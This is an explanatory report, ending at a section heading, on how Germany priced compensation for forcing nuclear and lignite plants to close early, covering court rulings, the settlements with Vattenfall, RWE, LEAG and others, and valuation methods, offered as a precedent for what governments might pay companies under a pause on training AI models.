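# Compensation for stranded assets in Germany's coal and nuclear phase-outs as a precedent for AI pauses

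## How Germany closed its nuclear and coal plants, and what it paid

Germany has shut all its nuclear power plants and is now shutting its coal plants, in both cases under laws that set earlier end dates than the owners had planned. Many of the plants were still profitable. The government agreed to pay four nuclear operators about €2.43 billion, and the two big producers of lignite (brown coal), RWE and LEAG, up to €4.35 billion. It promised the coal regions a further €40 billion. A stranded asset is property that loses value before the end of its expected life because law or markets change, and the German payments are a fairly detailed example of how a state can price one.

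Germany's record is relevant to a possible AI pause, a government-imposed stop, temporary or open-ended, on training AI models above a set capability or computing limit. Training is the stage in which a company produces a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, so a pause would not by itself stop anyone from using existing models. No government has ordered one, so there is no direct evidence of what a state would end up paying the companies. Germany has stopped profitable industries and worked out what to pay for doing so, and the contracts, court rulings and much of the arithmetic are public.

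### The nuclear phase-out

Gerhard Schröder's centre-left government and the nuclear operators agreed on a nuclear exit in 2000 and signed the agreement in 2001. Parliament wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act in 2002. The act gave each plant a residual electricity volume, the amount it could still produce before its right to operate lapsed, rather than a closing date. The negotiators had assumed a standard life of 32 years per reactor, which came to roughly 2,600 terawatt-hours for the whole fleet from the start of 2000. Operators could also transfer volumes between plants, typically from an older one to a newer one. A volume therefore had value apart from the reactor it came with, which is why the largest item in the later nuclear settlement was compensation for electricity that was never produced.

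In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government raised the volume of electricity that reactors could generate by enough for another 12 years of operation on average. Operators began investing in plants they now expected to run much longer. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the government took the oldest reactors offline under a three-month moratorium. That August, an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act cancelled the extension and set a final date for every reactor, the last at the end of 2022. Eight reactors closed immediately. Before Fukushima, the country's 17 reactors had supplied around a quarter of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

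The fixed dates were a problem for any operator with more volume than it could use in time. The Swedish company Vattenfall, whose plants Krümmel and Brunsbüttel were among the eight, argued that it had this problem. The operators sued, and in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court found that the 2011 law had violated some of their property rights. In 2020 it found the government's first attempt at a remedy inadequate. In March 2021 the government settled with all four companies, which dropped their lawsuits in return. The last three reactors (Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2) ran slightly past the deadline because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and closed on 15 April 2023.

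### The coal phase-out

Closing the coal plants was a larger undertaking. Coal still supplied 31% of German electricity in 2022, and lignite plants alone produced about half of the power sector's CO2 emissions in 2021, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023), the European Commission's ruling on RWE's compensation. In June 2018 the government appointed the Coal Commission, a panel with members from politics, business and civil society, to find terms that most of the country could accept. In January 2019 the panel proposed ending coal power by 2038, with negotiated closures for lignite and tenders for closing hard coal plants and small lignite plants.

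Parliament largely followed this advice. The closure law of August 2020 (KVBG) lowers the permitted coal capacity to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2022, 17 gigawatts in April 2030 and zero by the end of 2038. For hard coal, it set up auctions in which owners bid for a payment to stop burning coal. Seven rounds up to 2023 bought out 41 facilities with about 10.7 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Coal phaseout* (2026), an announcement by the federal grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Since 2024 the agency has been able to order plants to close without compensation, starting with the oldest.

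Germany handled lignite differently because the plants and mines cannot be separated. Lignite holds little energy for its weight, so hauling it over long distances is uneconomic, and power companies build their plants beside the pits. In the Rhineland, RWE owns all the pits. The plants rely on the mines for fuel and are their main customers. Opencast mines also cover so much land that operators must plan digging and restoration many years ahead, which makes it awkward to let an auction decide which plant closes when. Hard coal plants are not tied to a mine in this way, since they can burn coal shipped from countries such as Australia. A lignite auction would also have had few bidders, because RWE and LEAG controlled 90% of capacity when the process began. Setting a closing date for a lignite plant also sets one for its mine, so the compensation includes the cost of restoring the land earlier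 than planned.

So the government negotiated with the operators. The closure law sets compensation at €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, and a contract between the state and the operators sets the closing dates and other terms. Parliament approved the contract in January 2021, and the parties concluded it on 10 February, according to Bundestag papers. The government could not pay yet because the compensation might be state aid, a selective advantage that an EU government gives a company. Such aid needs the European Commission's approval.

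While the Commission was still investigating, RWE agreed in October 2022 with the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia to leave coal by 2030 instead of 2038. Three units of about 1 gigawatt each will now close on 31 March 2030, almost nine years early. The agreement also kept two older units, which were due to close at the end of 2022, on the market until March 2024 to save gas. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) confirms that the company gets no extra money for the earlier date. The Commission approved the payment to RWE on 11 December 2023.

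LEAG, which runs the lignite plants and mines in Lusatia, in eastern Germany, kept its original closure dates of 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038. Approval of its compensation took almost two years longer because the European Commission worried that LEAG would be paid too much and insisted on payment in stages. The Bundestag passed the necessary changes to the contract on 6 November 2025, and the Commission announced its consent on 18 November, as Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025) reports.

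### The payments

| Recipient | Sum | What it was for | Legal basis | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vattenfall (nuclear) | €1.425 billion | Residual electricity volumes it could no longer use | Settlement contract and amended Atomic Energy Act, 2021 | Agreed March 2021 |
| RWE (nuclear) | €880 million | Unusable residual volumes, and investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension | As above | Agreed March 2021 |
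| EnBW (nuclear) | €80 million | Investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension | As above | Agreed March 2021 |
| E.ON (nuclear) | €42.5 million | Investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension | As above | Agreed March 2021 |
| RWE (lignite) | €2.6 billion | Lost profits and extra mine costs from early closure | Closure law, section 44; 2021 contract, amended 2022 | EU approval December 2023 |
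| LEAG (lignite) | Up to €1.75 billion | Fixed extra costs of early closure, then lost profits by formula | Closure law, section 44; 2021 contract, amended 2025 | EU approval November 2025 |

LEAG's €1.75 billion is a ceiling, unlike RWE's fixed €2.6 billion. According to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the first stage covers costs such as support for workers and additional post-mining work, and the amount for lost profits remains undecided until the plants close. The table leaves out the hard coal auctions and some separate payments for keeping lignite units on standby.

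It also leaves out structural aid, which is public money for the economy of a region that loses an industry. A separate 2020 law provides up to €40 billion of this aid, including about €17 billion for Lusatia, Niederlausitz aktuell reported when parliament voted. The €40 billion is about nine times what the lignite companies can receive in compensation. It funds projects such as railways, research institutes and hospitals, and none of it compensates owners for closed plants. People sometimes add the aid and the compensation together as "the cost of the coal exit", which is reasonable for a budget but misleading as a measure of what the state paid for stopping a business.

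### How to value a closed plant

One way to value a closed plant is by its book value, which is its purchase cost minus yearly write-downs. An asset is amortised when its book value reaches zero. Most of RWE's lignite units date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Germany told the European Commission that the oldest 14 of the 16 would have been fully written down by their closing dates under the closure law. The other two, Neurath F and G, opened in 2012 and would have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030 on their original schedule. Paying RWE only the book value of its power stations, without land or mines, would therefore have cost about a fifth of its €2.6 billion compensation.

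Most of the argument over lignite was about forgone profit, meaning what an owner would have earned if the state had let the plant run past the ordered closing date. An old plant can still make money after its book value has fallen to zero. Forgone profit can't be observed, so estimating it requires assumptions about how long the plant would have run without the closure order, what its electricity would have sold for, and what the owner would have paid for the right to emit CO2. Small changes in these assumptions can change the estimate a lot, and the two parties who know the most about them, the owner and to a lesser degree the ministry, both have a stake in the result.

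The profits would also have come in over many years, and a euro in 2035 is worth less than a euro now. Net present value (NPV) converts future payments to their worth at one date by dividing each payment by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until the payment, and adding up the results. For example, RWE's last instalment of €318 million is due in 2029, nine years after 2020. At the 7.5% rate Germany used in its original estimate of lignite profits, that instalment is worth 318 / 1.075^9, or about €166 million, in 2020. At 2% it is worth €266 million.

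The 2022 deal kept RWE's total at €2.6 billion, so "no additional compensation" is right about the total, but RWE was to get the money sooner, which made it worth more. The deal replaced 15 equal yearly instalments with ten, four of €173 million and then six of €318 million. Discounted to 2020 at 7.5%, the old schedule is worth about €1.64 billion and the new one about €1.82 billion. That rate is high for money a government owes, and at 2% the gain shrinks from roughly €180 million to €80 million. These estimates assume that each instalment arrived on its due date, but the first ones were late because they had to wait for the Commission.

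### Where the coal exit stands in December 2026

Coal plants are leaving the market faster than the law requires. On 1 September 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur announced that it would order no closures this year, the third time it has not needed to. Closures are about 2,100 megawatts ahead of what the 2029 target requires, according to the agency's *Informationen zur Ermittlung des Anordnungsvolumens für die gesetzliche Reduzierung* (2026). This is partly because of the lignite closures under the contract and partly because owners of hard coal and small lignite plants closed them voluntarily.

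Germany had retired over 14 gigawatts of coal capacity by the end of 2025, about a third of what it had at the time of the deal, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Driven by markets, Germany's coal exit remains on track amid energy crisis*. About 15 gigawatts each of hard coal and lignite remained, though much of the hard coal is in a reserve that runs only when the grid needs it. Coal's share of electricity production fell less than capacity did, from 23.3% in 2020 to 20.4% in 2025. Hauke Hermann of the Öko-Institut, a research institute that took part in the Coal Commission's talks, thinks high carbon prices and comparatively low gas prices could end coal power as early as 2031. A long period of expensive gas might delay this if carbon prices don't rise too. If he is right, plants allowed by law to run until 2038 would have earned little in their last years anyway, so a counterfactual that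 assumes healthy profits in the mid-2030s is too generous to the owners.

The closure law required the government to report by 15 August 2026 on how the coal exit has affected supply security, prices and climate targets. The economy ministry has postponed the report to late spring or early summer 2027, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Government pushes German coal exit stocktake to 2027*, because it wants to include the results of this year's tenders for new gas-fired plants. The report will also consider whether the national end date could be brought forward to 2035, and whether RWE's last units should close in 2030 or go into a reserve.

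That second point has become contentious. *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland* (Amelang, 2026) reports that the office of Hendrik Wüst, premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, now leaves open whether the state will need coal power beyond 2030. The winners of the first gas tender have until 2031 to bring their plants online, a year after the coal units are due to stop. The 2022 agreement allows the government to hold about 3 gigawatts of those units in reserve until the end of 2033. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said in August that the 2030 date stood and that the government had not asked for an extension, according to Reuters' *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026).

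## When German law requires the state to pay for a forced closure

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees property but does not guarantee that owners can keep using it as before. Parliament determines the content and limits of ownership, and owners have a duty to use their property in a way that also serves the public. Whether the state has to pay for closing a business therefore depends first on the kind of interference involved and only then on how much the owner loses.

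### Taking property and restricting its use

Under German law, an expropriation transfers property to the state or a third party, as when the state acquires a field to build a road, and the state always owes compensation. A content-and-limits provision restricts how owners may use property that they keep. They usually have to accept this without compensation, even if the restriction leaves the property with almost no use. A company that keeps its power plant but may no longer run it therefore has no automatic claim to compensation.

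A content-and-limits provision must be proportionate. It must help achieve a legitimate aim, restrict owners no more than an equally effective alternative would, and impose a burden on them that is reasonable given what the public gains. Parliament must also treat comparable owners alike and take account of legitimate expectations, meaning an investor's legally protected trust that the rules will stay as they are.

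A law can be justified in general but impose a loss on one owner so heavy or unequal that German lawyers call it an exceptional burden (*Sonderopfer*). Parliament must then reduce the burden, first through exemptions and transition periods, and with money only as a last resort. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the main ruling on the nuclear exit, owners facing a disproportionate restriction must also challenge the law itself rather than accept the restriction and claim compensation.

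Even when the state owes money, it may owe less than the owner lost. In its decision on RWE, the European Commission contrasts constitutional compensation with ordinary damages. Under ordinary damages, someone who wrecks a car has to put its owner in the position they would have been in without the accident. Constitutional compensation covers only the direct financial loss, and only the part that exceeds what the owner could reasonably bear. Forgone profit is a measure of ordinary damages, so an estimate of it can easily exceed what Article 14 requires.

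### Why the nuclear exit was not an expropriation

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall brought the complaints that led to the 2016 judgment. They challenged only the 2011 acceleration of the phase-out, not the 2002 phase-out itself, so the court started from the fact that every reactor already had a limited life.

The court rejected the companies' argument that the 2011 law had at least partly expropriated them by taking away a measurable quantity of electricity that they had the right to produce. It held that the residual electricity volumes were not property in their own right, since a volume is worthless without a reactor and operators could transfer it only to other German plants. The constitution protected ownership of the plants, and the volumes defined how much the owners could use them. More importantly, when parliament cancelled a volume, the right to produce that electricity disappeared, and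 neither the state nor a competitor received it.

Earlier rulings were inconsistent about whether a measure is an expropriation only if the state or someone else acquires the property. The court ruled that acquisition is required, partly because the state often removes property it does not want to own. For example, it confiscates the proceeds of crime and bans the import of certain dog breeds. If these measures counted as expropriations, the state would owe compensation every time. The same reasoning would apply to most things a government bans because they are dangerous, so it is very hard for the owner of a banned business in Germany to get compensation automatically.

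Two smaller findings also limit what owners can claim. An operating licence for a nuclear plant is not property, because it only lifts a general prohibition on a dangerous activity. The constitutional protection of an established business does not cover the mere prospect of revenue and profit.

### Why operators had no claim to the 2010 volumes

When Germany cancelled the 2010 extension, the operators lost production rights for more than 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, nearly twice what remained of their 2002 allocation. This was by far their largest loss, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state owed them nothing for that electricity.

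Parliament had granted the extra volumes for energy policy reasons. They did not compensate for any earlier restriction, and in the court's view the operators had not earned them through a contribution of their own. The operators had made payments under a development fund agreement, but the court said that contract governed any refund. The extension was only three months old when the government declared the moratorium, so the operators could hardly claim to have built their business around it.

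The public interest weighing against the operators was large, because closing the reactors an average of 12 years earlier reduced both the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to dispose of. The operators objected that the risk had not changed, since parliament had judged it acceptable in late 2010 and the Fukushima accident had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The court accepted that the risk had not changed but held that parliament could still change its mind when the public did, because how much risk to accept from a technology with a very small chance of causing enormous damage is partly a political decision.

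The court said that a political wish to follow changing public values will often not justify a sudden reversal that devalues protected investments. The reversal must also serve weighty public interests, based on risks that can realistically be recognised. The nuclear phase-out met this condition, but the court declined to say in general how much weight public fear should have.

### The two losses that parliament had to make good

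The 2002 volumes had much stronger protection. Vattenfall would be unable to produce about 46 TWh in its own plants before the closing dates, roughly two-thirds of the volume it had left at the end of 2010. RWE would be unable to produce 36 to 42 TWh, around a fifth of its remaining volume. For comparison, the court assumed that an average reactor produces 10 TWh a year.

These volumes were themselves compensation for the phase-out law of 2002, which ended the operators' freedom to run their reactors without a time limit. Parliament made the volumes large enough for operators to recover their investment and make an adequate profit, and the government guaranteed that they could operate undisturbed until the volumes were used up. Nuclear power had received large public subsidies for decades, but the court did not think this cancelled the operators' claim, since they had paid to build and maintain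 the plants.

When parliament creates a transitional rule to protect people's trust, it can end the rule early only if keeping it would seriously harm important public interests. A new assessment of the risk is not enough. Here the harm would have been small, because the electricity in question was about eight and a half years of output from one reactor, compared with about 262 reactor-years in the whole 2002 allocation. Parliament could have avoided the problem by arranging the closing dates differently, without changing the final exit date.

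The burden also fell unevenly on the companies. E.ON and EnBW had more than enough capacity to use up their volumes. Krümmel, which Vattenfall owned jointly with E.ON, had to close after about 27 years, the only reactor to fall well short of the standard 32. Nobody named a specific current safety defect that would explain the early closure. RWE's surplus came mainly from Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had already shut when parliament allocated its volume. RWE had received that volume in a settlement for dropping a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrawing a licence application.

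Vattenfall and RWE could have sold their surplus only to E.ON and EnBW, which by the court's figures had room for only about half of it and so could largely have set the price. The court therefore considered only what each company could use within its own group. It also rejected the argument that Vattenfall had caused its own surplus through long outages at Krümmel before August 2011, because the 2002 law set no deadline and operators had no reason to hurry.

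The other loss was frustrated investment, which is money spent in justified reliance on a law that the state then reversed. Operators had no claim to the extra electricity from the 2010 extension, but some had spent money on their plants to produce it. RWE, for example, said that without the extension it would have shut Biblis A in mid-2011 and not paid for further retrofits. The court held that parliament had encouraged such spending and that operators did not have to expect a reversal within the same legislative period.

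This protection lasted about 20 weeks, from 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag passed the extension, to 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. The governing parties had announced the extension in their coalition agreement a year earlier, and the bill reached parliament in September 2010, but a company that invested in reliance on either did so at its own risk. Once parliament had voted, operators could rely on the extension despite the long dispute over whether it was constitutional.

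The operators could therefore recover money they had spent because of the extension, but not the profit they had expected from it. If the state made up for a lost 2002 volume, it did not also have to refund the investments made to produce that electricity. The same court has also protected early spending outside nuclear power. In June 2020 it found the Offshore Wind Energy Act unconstitutional because the act offered no compensation for existing planning work, according to the law firm GÖRG's *Verfassungswidrigkeit des Windenergie-auf-See-Gesetzes hinsichtlich fehlender Ausgleichsregelung für bestehende Planungen und Untersuchungen* (2020).

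The court left the remedy for the nuclear operators to parliament. Parliament could let some reactors run longer, make it possible to transfer volumes on reasonable terms, or pay an appropriate sum, which did not have to cover the companies' full losses. It had until 30 June 2018 to act, and the closing dates stayed in force in the meantime. The operators lost more than they won, and the court ordered the state to refund only a third of RWE's and Vattenfall's legal expenses and a quarter of E.ON's.

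### How a company owned by Sweden could sue

Vattenfall belongs entirely to the Swedish state, which made it unclear whether the company could invoke fundamental rights. These rights protect people against the state, so companies that the German state controls can't invoke them. Otherwise the state would be claiming rights against itself.

This argument doesn't work for Sweden, which has no duty to guarantee anyone's rights under the Basic Law. But Vattenfall also had no private owners for Article 14 to protect. The Federal Constitutional Court used EU law to resolve the question. Vattenfall's parent had used its freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to set up business in other member states, when it founded the German subsidiary. Without a constitutional complaint, the subsidiary would have had no legal remedy against the 2011 law. Its private competitors could file such a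 complaint, and a company owned by a German public body could at least have relied on that body to defend its interests within the state.

The court called this an exception and based it on the special circumstances of the case. A company owned by a non-EU government could not rely on the same freedom, so it might be unable to bring such a complaint.

### The repair law that never took effect

In the summer of 2018, Parliament passed a law to fix both problems. The law was to take effect once the European Commission either approved it under the state aid rules or issued a binding statement that it did not need approval. Germany never formally notified the Commission of the law. Officials in the Commission's competition department sent a letter saying they assumed no notification was necessary, and the German environment ministry announced that the law was in force from 4 July 2018.

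Vattenfall complained again and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) noted that EU rules describe such letters as informal and non-binding. The condition was therefore unmet, and the law had never come into force, despite the ministry's announcement. As a result, the operators still had no right to compensation for unused volumes or frustrated investments nine years after the closures.

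The court added that the law would have been inadequate anyway. Its provisions on unused volumes could have reduced the operators' claims twice over, according to Clean Energy Wire. Vattenfall wanted compensation for any volume it could not sell on normal market terms. Verfassungsblog's *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* ("Avoidable and predictable", 2020) reports that the draft had already drawn heavy criticism at a Bundestag hearing. The order left parliament with the same duty as before and the government in a weak position. The settlement followed within half a year, in March 2021.

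### Whether Germany owed anything for coal

The German government agreed to pay for lignite closures before anyone had established that it was legally required to. In 2023, the European Commission concluded that Germany could have ordered RWE's plants to close on the same dates without paying anything. The Commission had to consider German constitutional law because state aid requires an advantage, and a company gains none from money that the state owes it anyway. RWE and LEAG therefore argued that Germany owed them the money, while Germany preferred to leave the question open.

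The Commission used the same categories as the Constitutional Court. RWE would keep its plants and land, so a law closing the plants would be a content-and-limits provision, and climate protection was a sufficient public interest. The Commission thought RWE would not suffer an exceptional burden, mainly because the company would have written down all but two of its 16 units by the time they closed. It took the usual amortisation period for a lignite plant, 25 years, from a 2018 study for the environment ministry by the legal scholar Thomas Schomerus and the lawyer Gregor Franßen. Most of RWE's units were at least twice that age.

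RWE also had no right to recover its costs before the rules changed. The Commission based this on a 2009 judgment about laying hens. A farm had a permit for its henhouse and expected the investment to pay off in 15 to 20 years. The state then introduced stricter welfare standards and applied them to existing farms. The court held that nobody can demand protection from new rules on the grounds that they have not yet recovered their investment. It also noted that people were already debating hen welfare when the farm got its permit, so the farm could have seen the change coming.

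The Commission argued that lignite companies had similar warning. Germany adopted its first national climate target in 1995 and decided in 2007 to cut emissions by 40% by 2020. By 2010 the federal government was considering a future in which fossil fuel plants would only provide balancing and reserve capacity. The Commission therefore thought that when RWE opened its two newest units, Neurath F and G, in 2012, it should have known they might not operate for long.

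Those two units also had seven and a half years' notice of their 2030 closing date, and RWE could use the sites for other purposes, including generating power from other fuels. The only unit without a real transition period was Niederaußem D, which closed at the end of 2020 after more than 50 years in operation. The Commission also said that even if a German court awarded compensation, it would probably be only for Neurath F and G, and therefore far below €2.6 billion.

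RWE had compared its position with that of the nuclear operators. The Commission gave a good answer: no law had ever guaranteed lignite plants a specific amount of production. It also argued, less convincingly, that the coal law contained a compensation scheme, unlike the nuclear law. That difference proves nothing, because the question was what Germany would have owed if it had ordered the closures without such a scheme.

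### The case for the coal companies

The companies' best argument is probably that lignite is by nature a long-term business and that the state helped to make it one. Authorities approved the plans for the opencast mines, and the companies had made their main investments before the phase-out. LEAG said that a fair transition period would let it dig enough lignite to recover its past and future investments, including the cost of restoring the land, and to earn an appropriate profit. On this view, if the state allowed less time, it should pay the difference. Parliament used a similar standard for nuclear plants in 2002.

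On this view, the state may owe compensation even when a power station has paid for itself, because closing it also strands the mine. The Commission discussed the amortisation of generating units but said little about the mines. RWE said that its title to the lignite was irrevocable and would lose all its value. Opponents replied that operating permits for mines usually last only two or three years, so RWE could not count on decades of mining.

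RWE also argued that it had already met its obligations under the EU's emissions trading system, which it regarded as the full set of rules for its CO2 emissions. The closure law required a further contribution from its plants in particular, which RWE called an exceptional burden. The Commission answered that emissions trading affects many industries and that the closure law has to be judged on its own. This doesn't fully answer RWE's objection that it had to do more than others in the same system. RWE put its total loss at €8.7 billion.

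Some of the companies' other claims look weaker after the 2016 judgment. RWE said that Article 14 protected its operating licences, but the court had refused to treat nuclear licences as property. RWE also claimed protection for its lignite business as a whole, but the court had said that a business is protected no further than the assets it consists of. LEAG also relied on the Energy Charter Treaty and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Commission's conclusion does not settle those claims because it concerns German law.

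The Commission's use of its evidence is also questionable. It attributed the laying-hens ruling to the Constitutional Court, but its own footnote shows that the Federal Administrative Court decided the case, and the farm faced stricter standards rather than an order to close. The date of 2010 is also doubtful, because a large power station takes years to build and RWE must have committed much of the money for Neurath F and G before then. The government also extended the life of nuclear plants in 2010 and dropped that policy within months, which suggests that energy plans from that year were not a very reliable guide.

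The Commission is probably right about the oldest units. Another 2018 study, by the Bundestag's research service, also found that the state could close older, amortised plants without compensation. Schomerus and Franßen agreed, though they advised a transition of one or two years to be safe. The answer is much less certain for the mines and the two newest units.

No German court has decided whether the state must compensate coal companies for forced closures. RWE and LEAG gave up their right to sue when they signed the 2021 contract. The hard coal company STEAG filed an urgent application with the Constitutional Court before the first closure auction, but the court dismissed it on formal grounds on 18 August 2020. STEAG (2020) complained that this left the constitutionality of the coal law unexamined. The Commission's view is therefore the most detailed official one, but it does not bind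 German judges interpreting the Basic Law.

### A test for other industries

The nuclear rulings and the dispute over coal suggest five questions to ask about any business that a government wants to stop. The questions apply when the owner keeps its property. If the state takes the property over, it has to pay regardless.

| Question | Stronger claim | Weaker claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the asset amortised? | The owner spent the money recently and has not recovered it | The owner has recovered its costs, or can do so before closure |
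| Was there official encouragement? | Parliament passed a law that invited the investment or guaranteed its use | Politicians announced plans, or the activity was merely legal |
| Was there notice? | The state reversed its policy without warning | The owner invested when restrictions were already likely |
| Was there time? | The business must close at once | The owner has years to adapt |
| Is another use possible? | The asset is useless for anything else | The owner can convert it or sell it at a fair price |

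These factors have to be weighed together, and some matter more than others. A statutory guarantee like the one from 2002 carries great weight. The lack of another use for the asset matters little if the owner recovered its investment long ago. An owner that fares much worse than its competitors for no good reason has a further argument, as Vattenfall did.

A transition period can also reduce or remove the need for compensation by giving a company time to write off its equipment. Suppose a company buys equipment for €100 million and writes it off evenly over five years. If the state bans its use after two years, €60 million of book value remains. If the state instead announces the ban after two years but allows three more years of use, the book value falls to zero. On the Commission's reasoning, there is then nothing left to compensate, even if the equipment could have kept earning money.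 If parliament had passed a law to encourage the purchase and then banned the equipment after two years without a transition period, the company would have a good claim to an appropriate part of the €60 million. It would probably have no claim to the profits it had hoped for, unless the law had also guaranteed a certain amount of use.

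## The 2021 nuclear settlement: a price for electricity that could not be produced

The Federal Constitutional Court left parliament to decide how much compensation was appropriate. The government and the four nuclear operators agreed on the sums on 5 March 2021 and signed a contract on 25 March. The talks followed almost ten years of lawsuits and took three meetings of about five hours each, according to the bill to amend the Atomic Energy Act, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021).

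### What the money was for

About 94% of the €2.428 billion compensated Vattenfall and RWE for residual electricity volumes allocated in 2002 that they could no longer use in their own reactors. The agreed price was €33.22 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the amendment sets the volume and payment for each plant.

RWE's payment is the easiest to check. The company had 25,900 gigawatt-hours, or 25.9 million MWh, left over from Mülheim-Kärlich:

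25,900,000 MWh × €33.22 = €860,398,000

A further €20 million for frustrated investments brought RWE's total to €880 million.

Vattenfall's volumes are harder to work out because it owned its two closed plants jointly with E.ON. Vattenfall's *Referentenentwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the company's comments on the draft law, explains the calculation for Krümmel. The plant had 88.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) left when the 2011 law took effect, and Vattenfall's half was 44.1 TWh. Vattenfall could still use 3.1 TWh of that in Brokdorf, an E.ON reactor in which it held a 20% stake, which left 41 TWh. E.ON agreed to buy 13 TWh of this at €13.92 per MWh, and the state added €19.30 per MWh so that Vattenfall got the full €33.22. Vattenfall owned two-thirds of Brunsbüttel, so it received compensation for two-thirds of that plant's remaining volume.

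| Volume | Company paid | TWh | State payment per MWh | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mülheim-Kärlich | RWE | 25.9 | €33.22 | €860.4 million |
| Brunsbüttel | Vattenfall | 7.3 | €33.22 | €243.6 million |
| Krümmel, unusable | Vattenfall | 28.0 | €33.22 | €930.9 million |
| Krümmel, sold to E.ON | Vattenfall | 13.0 | €19.30 | €250.9 million |

Vattenfall's total came to €1.606 billion, including the €181 million from E.ON, according to the environment ministry's summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

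The other €142.5 million was for frustrated investments. EnBW got €80 million, E.ON €42.5 million and RWE €20 million, together about half of the roughly €280 million they had applied for. The 2011 law also introduced the fixed closing dates that left Vattenfall and RWE with unusable volumes. *Die Schlussrechnung* (2021), a comment in the economics journal Wirtschaftsdienst, is therefore too narrow in treating only the €142.5 million as the price of the government's reversal on nuclear power.

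E.ON was one of the largest nuclear operators but received the least money, €42.5 million, because it had enough reactors still running to use up its volumes. The contract also let E.ON use its own share of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel volumes, 47.8 TWh, without paying for it. At €33.22 per MWh, that electricity was worth about €1.6 billion.

E.ON had already bought much of this electricity from the company that owned Krümmel. That company now had to refund the price of 37 TWh, without interest. Its two owners, E.ON and Vattenfall, had agreed on €27.83 per MWh in 2019. If E.ON paid that price throughout, the refund was about €1 billion. E.ON owned half of Krümmel, so it bore about half of the refund itself. Vattenfall bore the other half, so it gained less than €1.425 billion from the settlement.

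The operators also got back several billion euros in nuclear fuel tax, but this was not compensation for closure, because the government would have owed the refund even if every reactor had stayed open. Germany charged the tax on fuel that reactors used between 2011 and 2016. The Constitutional Court declared it void in 2017, as *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* explains. The government had defended it as a consumption tax. The court disagreed, because reactor fuel is a production good and parliament had expected the operators, not consumers, to bear the cost. It was therefore a new kind of tax, which the federal government had no power to invent.

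### How the negotiators arrived at €33.22

The court had objected that Vattenfall and RWE were worse off than their competitors. The negotiators therefore estimated what E.ON could earn by producing the same electricity in its own reactors between 2019 and 2022. In a report to the Bundestag's environment committee, the environment ministry, BMU (2021), describes the calculation roughly as follows:

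1. Take an average electricity price from the spot and futures markets, since operators usually sell part of their output in advance.
2. Subtract the costs per MWh of a nuclear plant that is actually running.
3. Add back expenses that involve no cash payment, such as depreciation.
4. Convert the surplus for each year into a single net present value per MWh.
5. Allow for tax at 30%.

This gives €23.25 after tax, or €33.22 before tax. The state paid the higher figure because the companies have to pay tax on the compensation. The audit firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton reviewed the calculation for the government and found it plausible. The ministry's description does not include the electricity prices, costs or discount rate.

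The price is a form of forgone profit, so it accounts for the costs that the companies avoided by not producing, but only the costs of a working reactor. Krümmel had been through long outages before 2011, and Mülheim-Kärlich had not run since 1988. The formula includes nothing for returning either to service, which would have been expensive or impossible. It assumes instead that someone would have produced the electricity in a reactor like E.ON's. This is reasonable because the 2002 law let operators transfer volumes between plants, but it is generous to companies that had no such reactor available.

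The treatment of depreciation also raises the price. The government's bill describes the price as revenue minus full costs, but the ministry's account adds depreciation back, so the cost of building the plant is not deducted. The ministry's method makes more sense for measuring a loss, because an owner has already paid for its plant and doesn't get that money back when the state stops production.

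Joint ownership affected the volumes but not the price. Vattenfall and E.ON had been arguing in court over who controlled the electricity from their shared plants. The contract divides it according to their shares and expressly leaves open whether this follows from company law, property law or an ordinary contractual claim. This let the parties settle without either side conceding the point.

The fixed sum protected the companies from falling electricity prices and reactor outages, but they gave up any gain from rising prices. The state would not pay more if they could use even less of their remaining volume than expected. In 2022 German wholesale electricity prices rose to several times their usual level. An operator with electricity still to sell could have earned far more than €33.22 per MWh, although less if it had sold most of its output in advance. Under the failed 2018 law, the companies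 would have learned the exact amount of their compensation only in 2023, according to World Nuclear News. By fixing the price in early 2021, the government probably avoided a much more expensive argument about what the lost electricity was worth.

Vattenfall also objected that the calculation included no interest for the years since 2011, although the bill states that interest was taken into account. The contract treats any claim to such interest as settled. BDEW's *Referentenentwurf für ein Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, the energy industry association's comments on the draft bill, presents the omission as a saving for taxpayers. This is only partly right. Interest from 2011 would make sense if the state had also paid what the volumes were worth in 2011. The agreed price reflects profits from 2019 to 2022, so the companies had not been waiting for that money since 2011.

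### Whether the price was too high

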